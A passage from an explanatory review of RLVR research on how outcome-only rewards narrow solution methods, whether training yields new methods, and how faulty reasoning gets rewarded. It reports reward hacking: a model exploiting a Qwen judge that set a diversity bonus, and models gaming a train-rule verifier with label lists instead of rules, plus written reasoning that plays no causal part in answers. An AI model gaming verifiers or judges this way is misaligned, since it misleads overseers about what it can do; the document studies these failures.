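A model could stop completing a route because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. To distinguish these causes, Zhou and Li give the model the first number and operation of a particular route, such as "4 ×", and have it do the rest of the calculation. At step 275, this raised the model's completion rate for the chosen route from 0.018 to 0.212.

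The nearly twelvefold rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same hint raised completion by a similar factor at step 50, from 0.009 to 0.113, before most of the narrowing. Giving the first move makes any puzzle easier and shows the model which of several routes the experimenter wants. The test also started each response with unfamiliar neutral text, which may have hurt performance. Without the hint, the late model solved only 6% of the puzzles by any route, far below its usual 28.5%.

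Given the same first moves, the model completed routes more often at step 275 than at step 50, although it found far fewer of them unaided. Zhou and Li also identified 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the model completed 47.5% at step 50 and 52.9% at step 275. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model had lost the ability to complete these routes.

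A second test supports the same conclusion. Zhou and Li took 1,530 correct solutions written by their program and measured the probability the model assigned to each token at training steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the average token up to the first operation became about 90 times less probable, compared with about 1.3 times for the average token after it. The largest drop was on the first number, which largely determines the solution's route.

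There is little left to do in Countdown after the first move, so these tests are biased towards finding that beginnings matter most. For longer problems, Zhou and Li used the first calculation in a response as a rough proxy for the choice of approach. They compared Qwen2.5 models on six mathematics benchmarks before and after training with SimpleRL, a public RLVR recipe. The entropy of the first calculation across responses fell by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 41% in the 14-billion-parameter model. They also had the trained models continue from first calculations that the base model had used but the trained models had dropped. The trained models reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on a selection from MATH, so most of these approaches were still usable.

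In one GSM8K problem, Henry means to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5 and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year. One solution is to work backwards, adding 5 to get 115, subtracting 15 to get 100 and halving to get 50. Another is to let *x* be last year's number and solve 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. The base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct responses. After SimpleRL, none of its 64 responses worked backwards, and 53 used the equation.

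Another series of models, OLMo-3, still used the backward solution in 6 of 64 responses after RLVR. Before RLVR, its developers had trained it on example solutions and then on pairs of better and worse responses. RLVR raised its average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 50.8% to 61.3%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell by only about 10%. Zhou and Li credit the staged training, which is plausible given how much the starting mix of methods matters. But the OLMo-3 and SimpleRL models also differ in their data and other training details, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference preserved the variety of methods. The OLMo-3 results still show that RLVR can raise accuracy considerably without a large loss of variety.

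The PPO run had no KL penalty, so its effect may be larger than that of training that keeps the model closer to its starting point. Lee and colleagues used a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.001.

### Several routes or several answers

ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues' benchmark, covers a wider range of tasks. In each of its five tasks, a program checks the response and identifies which solution it contains, so counting the different solutions doesn't require a language model as judge. Some of the tasks concern methods and others concern conclusions.

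| Task | What the model submits | Solutions differ in | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | An expression that equals a target | The calculation | Route |
| MathIR | A list of operations that solves a linear equation | The equations along the way | Route |
| Graph colouring | Colours for linked points, with no two neighbours alike | The colouring | Answer |
| Python factors | A short program that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The divisors returned | Answer |
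| PantryPlan | Ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | Answer |

The main measure is the chance that two correct responses to the same question contain different solutions. If *q*ᵢ is solution *i*'s share of the correct responses, this chance is 1 − Σqᵢ². For the ball problem, the chance would be about 0.17 if the odds between the two methods were 10 to 1, and about 0.02 if they were 100 to 1.

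d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each task with GRPO and two relatives of it, using five random seeds. Dr.GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives successes more weight when they are scarce. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. Six of the 15 involve routes, so it fell in at least five of those. On the Python task, the untrained model had solved 73 of 128 test questions in more than one way, and after Dr.GRPO the number was as low as 22.

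The route tasks differ slightly from grading with an answer key that ignores the working, because in them the route is the answer. The MathIR prompt asks for a list of operations and tells the model not to report the value of *x*, and the Countdown prompt asks for the expression with no explanation. These results show that rewarding acceptable responses equally doesn't preserve their variety, whether they differ in route or in answer. Lee and colleagues' experiment is the more direct test of methods that appear only in the written reasoning.

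d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open frontier models, which gave very uniform answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the third level of graph colouring correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at one question produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. With 512 attempts per question on the harder MathIR levels, it found about one route, although each question had at least five.

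These figures don't isolate RLVR as the cause, because the researchers had no versions of these models from before reinforcement learning and commercial developers combine several kinds of training. Diversity also depends on the prompt and on whether explicit reasoning is switched on. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the hints about solving order from the MathIR prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's expected number of routes among eight correct responses rose by about 0.9. Switching off explicit reasoning made the correct answers of Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 more varied and those of GPT-5.6 Sol less varied. A weak model can also look diverse simply because it has no consistent way of answering. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.570 on the diversity measure, against an average of 0.232 for the frontier models, but it solved only 27% of the questions.

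### Is the variety worth having?

Lee and colleagues found that using several methods helps when a model answers a question several times and the majority answer wins. With 16 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the majority was right on 58.1% of problems when all the solutions followed one approach and on 64.9% when they were spread over four. The typical quality of a single solution was the same in both cases. A likely reason for the difference is that solutions that share an approach tend to contain the same mistakes. If a model always solves a problem by one reliable method, though, it may not need another.

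The benefit of writing solutions by several approaches depends on whether the model can carry out the alternatives. Lee and colleagues trained one model to write three solutions by different approaches and another to write the same solution in three formats. The first was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the second on problems whose alternative approaches the model could carry out. On 30 problems whose alternatives were too hard for it, the gain was 3.5 points and could have been due to chance.

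Variety also helps when the usual solution is ruled out. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Dr.GRPO with a version designed to preserve different solutions. They took sets of four correct responses, then removed something the solutions could rely on, such as a colour or an arithmetic operation. The more varied model still had a valid solution about 20 percentage points more often in graph colouring and 10 points more often in Countdown. In MathIR, where it had barely more variety, the difference was 0.1 points.

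### Repairs that leave the answer key alone

Asking a model for another method does little to recover the ones it has stopped using, even if it can still use them. When Zhou and Li asked the late Countdown model for a different valid method, its coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.125. Making its sampling more random raised coverage to 0.127 and lowered accuracy slightly.

Combining the model with an earlier version of itself worked better. Averaging the weights in some of the later layers with those from step 50 raised coverage to 0.152 without reducing accuracy. Taking half of the responses from the step-50 model and half from the final one raised it to 0.211, but accuracy on a single try fell from 27.8% to 16.1%. Both approaches require a saved copy of the earlier model and can restore only what that model could do.

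Other repairs change the training. To counter the feedback they describe, Lochab and colleagues propose Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which redistributes reinforcement among the correct responses in a group to even out their probabilities. It doesn't change the answer key or which responses pass. But d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that spreading probability evenly over responses doesn't necessarily spread it evenly over solutions. If seven differently worded responses use the range formula and one uses the triangle, treating all eight equally still gives the range formula most of the probability.

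A more direct option is to reward correct responses more when their strategy is rare in the group. GAPO does this by weighting each correct response according to how common its solution is. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tested GAPO on a model with half a billion parameters, it raised the probability that two correct responses differed, compared with Dr.GRPO. The increase was 0.34 in Countdown and 0.65 in PantryPlan, but averaged only 0.225 over the five tasks. Like UCPO, GAPO can promote a rare solution only if the current group contains one.

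Replay removes that restriction. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' version, the training program stores the first correct example of each solution the model finds for a question, up to 16 examples. It then trains the model on the stored examples with equal weight, however often each solution turns up later. The model therefore keeps practicing a solution that it found once and then stopped producing.

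Averaged over the five tasks, replay gave higher accuracy and more diversity than all eight alternatives, including UCPO and GAPO. Replay's developers ran the comparison on their smallest model and did not tune the rival methods for the benchmark, so the ranking is provisional, but the gain over ordinary training is large enough to take seriously. Adding replay to Dr.GRPO raised the diversity measure in Countdown from 0.017 to 0.538. Replay can preserve only what the model has already found, and in MathIR, the other task with several routes, diversity rose only from zero to 0.018, although accuracy improved a great deal.

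Storing only one solution per question achieved 58% of the average gain in diversity, perhaps because regularly training on one successful solution keeps the rest of the training from degrading the model. The remaining 42% came from storing several solutions and weighting them equally.

Replay has a more basic difficulty on ordinary mathematics problems. It leaves the answer key unchanged, but it requires a way to distinguish different stored solutions, and a verifier that compares final answers doesn't provide one. When d'Aliberti and colleagues applied replay to standard mathematics benchmarks, they could therefore store only one solution per problem. Replay did recover much of the pass@32 that Dr.GRPO had lost, but that doesn't show whether it preserved any methods.

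A stronger KL penalty requires no such information, but its effect depends on what the model could do before training. In PantryPlan, where the untrained model's responses were already varied, a high penalty coefficient gave more diversity than replay and slightly higher accuracy. In MathIR, the same coefficient preserved a little more diversity than replay, but only 21% of questions had at least one correct response in eight attempts, compared with 82% with replay.

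### Rewarding diversity itself

Some developers add a bonus for diversity to the reward for a correct answer, which again raises the problem of measuring diversity. Lee and colleagues tested a method called DIVER that rewards correct responses for differing in wording or in their equations. The trained 3-billion-parameter model became more varied by these measures, but between steps 25 and 100 about 81% of the gain in textual variety came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. Over three runs, coverage averaged 1.613 with the wording bonus and 1.753 with the equation bonus, neither a clear improvement on plain GRPO's 1.707.

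During training, Lee and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 language model with 35 billion parameters to sort each group's correct responses by approach. They gave each response a bonus that shrank as more responses in the group shared its approach. In one version, a response whose approach appeared *n* times received a bonus of 1/n, so a response with a unique approach received four times the bonus of one whose approach appeared four times. Two other versions used gentler formulas based on square roots.

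All three failed. GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, counted between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches per 16 correct solutions, fewer than the 1.786 after plain GRPO. The Qwen judge, which set the bonus, counted between 1.66 and 1.79, about the same as for GRPO and below the base model's 2.03. Under one of the square-root formulas, coverage fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the Qwen judge by producing responses that this judge counted as distinct but an independent judge did not.

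That reading is reasonable, but the disagreement between judges doesn't prove it. A similar reversal appears in the run that rewarded varied wording, where no judge influenced the training. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Claude Sonnet 5 in the base model but fewer after that run, 1.519 against 1.756. Judges may differ more on some styles of writing than on others. The experiment also used only one size of model. Still, the bonus did not preserve the base model's variety by either judge's count.

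The highest coverage in these experiments came from training without any reward. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on Countdown puzzles, each with several solutions. The model found 70.9% of all solutions to the test puzzles, compared with 26.8% for the late model in the GRPO series, but it was right less often on single tries (33.3% compared with 42.9%). Coverage rose steadily with the number of solutions shown per puzzle, from 47.1% with one to 76.6% with eight. This training relied on a program that could list the solutions in advance, which is possible for Countdown but not for most problems in mathematics or science.

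## Can this training produce methods the model did not use before?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked solutions. An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the model may develop methods that no teacher would have demonstrated. This possibility makes "zero" training attractive. In this approach, which DeepSeek introduced with R1, developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread belief that RLVR leads models to develop new patterns of reasoning on their own, as earlier programs discovered new strategies in Go.

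### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

AlphaGo Zero, one of those programs, started without human games and improved by playing against itself. It could learn moves that experts would have rejected, because the rules of Go determine who wins regardless of expert opinion. An answer key for a disputed scientific question, by contrast, records an opinion.

This difference matters less for methods, because any method that reaches the keyed answer earns the reward. But self-play has another advantage. Almost every game of Go has a winner, so even two beginners produce a success to reinforce, whereas every rollout on a hard question can fail.

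Yue and colleagues add that a language model has far more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, and that it starts from pretraining instead of from scratch. Without pretraining, the model would produce random text, which would almost never solve a problem. But pretraining also limits the search, because a response that differs greatly from what the model learned in pretraining is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward. Most rewarded responses therefore resemble solutions the model already writes.

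### Do trained models solve anything new?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The base models usually overtook the trained ones once both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate questions in mathematics and physics, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four more.

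Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind accepted answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

The size of the effect depends on how long training lasts. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

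| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, first try | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, first try | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, first-try accuracy had more than doubled on both sets, but pass@256 had hardly changed. With three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test was slightly higher than the base model's. The paper's claim that base models consistently score higher at large *k* is therefore too strong, but pass@256 clearly declines with longer training.

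Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model. Their measure is perplexity, which for a response of *T* tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability that the base model gives to token *t* after all the earlier ones. A low value means that the base model predicts the response well on average. They took two AIME problems and sampled 16 responses to each from both models. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was in the lower part of the range for its own.

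Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens is a poor way to detect a new method. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 499 tokens in a 500-token solution, but only 0.001 to the one token that commits it to an unusual method. The solution's perplexity is 1.126, compared with 1.111 if every token had a probability of 0.9. The perplexity would look ordinary, even though the base model would use this method only about once in a thousand attempts. In Countdown, Zhou and Li found that training had its largest effect on early tokens that commit the model to a method.

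*The Invisible Leash* makes a similar comparison with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per question in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained by a recipe called ProRL, the base and trained models found 2,388 correct answers in common. The base model found another 175 that the trained model missed, and the trained model found 48 that the base model missed. All eight trained models in the study lost more correct answers than they gained, though the difference was sometimes small. A small OLMo-2 model, for example, lost 104 and gained 83.

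Some of these changes could be due to chance. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked at test questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered correctly between one and four times in 256 attempts. After RLVR, the model got 17% of them wrong on every attempt. The researchers conclude that RLVR sacrifices the hardest questions to improve on easier ones. But a model that averages two correct answers per 256 attempts at a question has a 13% chance of getting none in the next 256, even if the model doesn't change.

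Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, take this noise into account and also dispute what a falling pass@256 means. If a model solves a question once in eight attempts on average, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that question can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but can make the model worse at other questions. Since most updates concern questions with at least one success, the training has many opportunities to lower pass@256 and few to raise it. A decline in overall pass@256 could therefore hide gains on particular questions.

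Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model for 20 passes through the MATH problems. Before training, the model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems from three other benchmarks. After two passes, it solved 70 of them at least once.

A single success is weak evidence of improvement. If the model hadn't changed, one success among 512 attempts would be as likely to fall in the second 256 as in the first. The chance that five successes would all fall in the second 256 is C(256, 5)/C(512, 5), or about 3%. Only three of the 70 problems had five or more successes.

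After training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 problems but could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model could. Counting only changes that involved at least five successes, it gained 3 problems and lost 32. Chen and colleagues are right that a falling total can conceal gains, but few of the gains in their experiment are well supported.

### Training on the failures

Chen and colleagues also trained the model only on questions where all eight rollouts had failed. Their reward penalised each wrong answer, so the model could learn from these questions without being rewarded for any correct solution. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they report, whereas training on questions with more successes tended to lower it.

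The model could already solve many of the questions, given enough attempts. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a model has a 50% chance of solving a question at least once in 256 attempts, then when given only eight attempts it will fail all of them about 98% of the time.

In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) show that when an update penalises one option in a simplified model, the logits of the other options rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Common options therefore gain the most, and options with almost no probability gain almost nothing. If language models behave similarly, the higher pass@256 probably came from solutions the model already produced now and then, not from new ones.

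A refined version of this training gives the most weight to questions the model failed on every attempt and ignores those it solves at least half the time. It raised first-try accuracy on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, the same as the base model's. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is a difference of three problems out of 30, from a single training run. These results suggest that RLVR need not shrink the set of questions a model can solve, but they are much weaker evidence that it enlarges the set.

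### Would longer training help?

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. In the first, the model mostly samples options that already have a high probability, and training reinforces the successful ones while a better but rare option stays rare. In the second, one successful option has almost all the probability, so its probability can rise little further. When the model occasionally samples the better option, that sample gets a higher reward than average, so training makes the better option more likely and the dominant one less likely.

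Their equation has the same form as the one from Sinha and colleagues, in which an option's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its lead over the average reward. Suppose a model uses the range formula with probability 0.98 and gets the keyed answer 80% of the time, and uses the triangle with probability 0.02 and always gets it. The average reward is 0.804. The triangle's reward is 0.196 above that average and the range formula's is 0.004 below it, so the update makes the triangle more likely, although slowly because the model seldom uses it. If both methods always succeeded, neither would gain. The second stage can therefore make a rare method more common, but only if it is more reliable than the common one.

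Pass@256 shows no sign of recovering in the runs described so far. It was still falling after 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' experiment. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between epochs 5 and 20, averaged over two benchmarks, while first-try accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Perhaps these runs were too short, or the better methods were too rare for the model to sample.

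ProRL is a procedure for much longer training. According to *The Invisible Leash*, it combines GRPO with a KL penalty, measures that keep the samples varied, and periodic resets of the reference model used to calculate the penalty. After a reset, the penalty no longer keeps the model near its starting point. But the optimum under a KL penalty does not change the relative odds of accepted responses, so resets let the model move further without favouring a rare method over a common one.

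*ProRL* reported gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model did poorly on. *The Invisible Leash* also found gains on some puzzles, such as colouring a graph of 20 points, but losses on others, such as working out family relationships. Longer training can evidently help a model solve questions it couldn't solve before, but these results don't show how it solved them.

### Why pass@k can't settle the question

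The main evidence on both sides doesn't show which methods a model used. *The Invisible Leash* treats all reasoning paths that lead to the same verified outcome as one, so its counts wouldn't change if a model reached that outcome by a different method.

A newly solved question doesn't prove that the model has a new method either. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. About 0.08% of its attempts succeed, so its pass@256 is about 18%. If practice raises its success rate at each step to 90%, 12% of its attempts succeed and its pass@256 is practically 100%, though it is using the same method with fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues also attribute some of the early gains from RLVR to models learning to present answers in the form the verifier expects.

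Conversely, a model's reasoning can change without its pass@k rising. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on up to eight of its own correct solutions per training question. Its accuracy on new questions rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on solutions from its RLVR-trained version instead, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the trained version's 74.8%.

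The solutions written after RLVR were clearly better teaching material. Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR produced good solutions that were absent from the base model's output. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the base model might have written similar solutions occasionally, and a better solution can use the same method with cleaner steps. But it is evidence against the idea that RLVR only makes a random selection of the base model's correct solutions more frequent.

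In another experiment, the base model was trained on a stronger model's solutions, using only questions the base model could already answer at least occasionally. Accuracy rose but pass@k did not, even though the training data came from a model that reasoned differently. A lack of improvement in pass@k is therefore weak evidence that a model's methods have stayed the same.

### Problems that defeat the familiar method

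*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether training produces new methods, using seven families of mathematics problems. In each family, a familiar method solves the training problems but fails on the test problems or becomes unmanageably long.

For instance, in one training problem the model must count the five-letter words that can be formed from three Cs, two As and two Ts. It can manage this by working through the cases. In the test problem, it must count the *n*-letter words that can be formed from *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Because *n* has no particular value, the model can't list the cases one by one. A short solution is to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

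Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 1,000 problems that familiar methods could solve. Accuracy rose on similar problems but stayed near zero on most tests that required a different method. One exception was finding the rank of a matrix, where the model had done unusually well on such tests before training, and training made it worse at them.

The matrix result suggests that reinforcing a familiar method can harm a model's performance on problems where that method doesn't work. But the design gave new methods little chance to develop, because the familiar method worked on every training problem and the model never needed an unconventional one to earn a reward. OMEGA shows that practice with one method doesn't reliably lead a model to another, but it leaves open whether training on problems that require a new method could teach the model one.

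### Learning to solve what the model never solved

In a later benchmark, DELTA, some of the same researchers did train models on problems the models couldn't solve at first. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based part of it on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so a model could not have memorised any. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

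A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, given 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it on 742 other puzzles from the family, using different rewards.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Full reward for passing every test, otherwise none | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress, then a stall with under 1% of programs fully correct |
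| Share of tests passed, followed by all-or-nothing reward | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The result in the first row follows from GRPO's formula. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from, but the model stalled when the researchers relied on it alone, a risk that Shang and colleagues describe. Combining the two rewards worked because partial credit helped the model reach the point where it occasionally sampled a full solution, which the all-or-nothing reward then reinforced.

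Sun and colleagues interpret the sudden rise as a sign that the model discovered a strategy the original model could not carry out. The unfamiliar programming language may explain some of the initial failures, but learning it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the model still failed almost every puzzle for hundreds of steps after the first phase. The rise is much stronger evidence of a new ability than a few extra successes in 256 attempts.

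It also shows a way around the limit that *The Invisible Leash* describes. A model that at first has practically no chance of writing a complete solution may still reach one if it is rewarded for the partly correct solutions it does write. This partial credit still depends only on what the finished program does, and doesn't show the model any strategy. But it requires an answer that can be partly right, such as a program that passes six tests out of ten. An answer that is a single number usually can't be partly right.

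The new strategy seems to have depended on related skills. In another experiment, the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice at recognising repeated colour patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, but similarly difficult practice at reading colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, even partial credit never produced a fully correct program.

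DELTA also tests how far learned methods transfer. The researchers trained the Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using six basic types of problem, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. The model then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two complications, compared with almost none before training. This is a modest kind of novelty, since the model is combining methods it practised separately. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those where the ball repeats its path exactly, much like the models in OMEGA.

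The main experiments with OMEGA, DELTA and ProRL used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so they may underestimate what the largest models can do. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture used an unexpected method, but we can't tell from that success whether the idea came from reinforcement learning, pretraining or a long search through possibilities the model already had.

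## Which faulty paths are rewarded because only the answer is checked?

When only the final answer is checked, a response with faulty reasoning is still rewarded if its answer matches the answer key. In the ball problem, the response with the wrong range formula received the same reward as the two sound derivations, and GRPO made all three more likely.

The two mistakes in that response, leaving out the 2 in sin 2θ and later halving the angle, cancel at every speed and distance, so a thousand versions of the question with different numbers would reward the same bad reasoning every time. A question about how far the ball travels would expose the error. For a ball thrown at 30° and 20 m/s, the wrong formula gives 20 metres, while the right answer is about 34.6. Training on answers alone can therefore correct a faulty path only if that path leads to a wrong answer on some of the training questions.

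Guessing is less reliable, and how often it earns a reward depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer in 10% of its responses and guesses at random in the rest. On questions with four options, 69% of the rewarded responses are guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME, less than 1% are guesses.

*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice training in models that read both text and images. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, training raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points when the model chose from options and by 12.0 points when it had to supply the answer. Rewarded guesses are a plausible cause of the smaller gain, and the researchers found wrong explanations that ended in the right option.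 But accuracy on multiple-choice questions also tends to start higher, which leaves less room for improvement.

Their remedy is to cut a response off partway, add slight noise to the image and have the model finish it several times. If *N* continuations give *m* different answers, the response gets a bonus proportional to (*N* − *m*)/*N*, because sound reasoning should lead to the same answer more consistently than guessing. The bonus raised average accuracy across six benchmarks by 7.7 points with one training algorithm, but by only 0.9 to 2.0 points with three others, including GRPO.

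The derivation of this bonus assumes that each problem has exactly one correct line of reasoning, on the grounds that most problems have a unique solution. But a problem with one correct answer can have several sound methods, and the ball problem has at least two. The bonus doesn't compare methods, so a solution that uses the velocity triangle could still receive all of it. If the model often made mistakes while finishing that solution, though, its answers would vary and the sound beginning would lose part of the bonus. A solution with the halving error would receive the full bonus if every continuation repeated the error.

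### A right answer without an explanation

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, told them which trains go east and which go west, and asked for the shortest rule that explains the difference. In a version with two trains, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could also give an answer that just lists train 0 as going east and train 1 as going west. A verifier that only compares each train's predicted direction with its actual one accepts both answers, although the list doesn't explain the difference or predict where a third train would go.

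To tell the two apart, the researchers reran each answer on a copy of the task in which the trains and cars had new names but the same properties. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list fails because it uses the old names. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original task and failed on the copy. The table gives some of their results for the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
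|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 74% of these tasks. Some shortcuts looked like rules. For instance, GPT-5 once listed particular cars and wrote that a train goes east if it has any of them, without mentioning any property the cars share.

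Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR because none of the models they class as trained without it took any. This comparison is weaker than it seems because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took 13 across all 1,000 tasks.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, checking one copy's answers on the original trains and the other's on the renamed trains. In the first run, the reward for matching the original labels kept rising after about step 250, while the score on renamed trains levelled off. By the end, the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

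In this task, the rule is the final output, so the fault lies in the answer rather than in hidden working. The stricter check is still a useful example for judging methods, because it rejects lists but accepts any rule that works, however the model found or worded it. Similarly, asking about the 30° throw as well as the original one in the ball problem would catch the wrong formula without penalising the use of the triangle.

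### Reasoning that plays no part in the answer

A model can also write a derivation that has little to do with how it gets its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to look for this.

The first, causal importance of reasoning, compares the model's answer before and after it has read its own reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after *k* tokens and make the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after all *T* tokens, the measure is

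(1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here applied to the chance of giving that answer or not. If the model is as confident of 15° before it has written a word as after the last step, the causal importance is zero.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests what a reader can work out from the text. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o mini, work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

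Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. The halving error could score well on both, because the model may rely on it and a reader can follow it to 15°. A flawless derivation that the model wrote after settling on its answer would have no causal importance.

Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem. Training generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Accuracy gains correlated with changes in sufficiency, but not significantly with changes in causal importance. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. These results suggest that rewarding answers doesn't guarantee that the reasoning matters, though it doesn't always make the reasoning empty.

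The researchers then trained the model to answer directly, with no written reasoning. The direct version was about 5 points more accurate on average on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on tasks where at least one had ended high. Many of the tasks where both measures were low are small manipulations, such as rotating a matrix or counting the ones in a binary number. A model may manage these without writing anything down, which is harder to do on longer problems.

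These findings make it harder to count a model's methods from its written solutions. A model could write out the triangle on one attempt and the range formula on the next, yet get 15° the same way both times. The counts of approaches in competition mathematics are probably more reliable, because those problems are hard to solve without writing out the steps.

Two remedies raised both causal importance and sufficiency. For eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model before RLVR on explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, without showing it the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance after RLVR was about 0.4, up from about 0.05 without them, and sufficiency was about 0.65, up from under 0.1. The other remedy added one of the measures to the reward during training and kept accuracy about the same. A bonus for sufficiency leaves the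 method open but favours reasoning that GPT-4o mini can follow, which could lower the reward for an unfamiliar derivation.

### Does sound reasoning win anyway?

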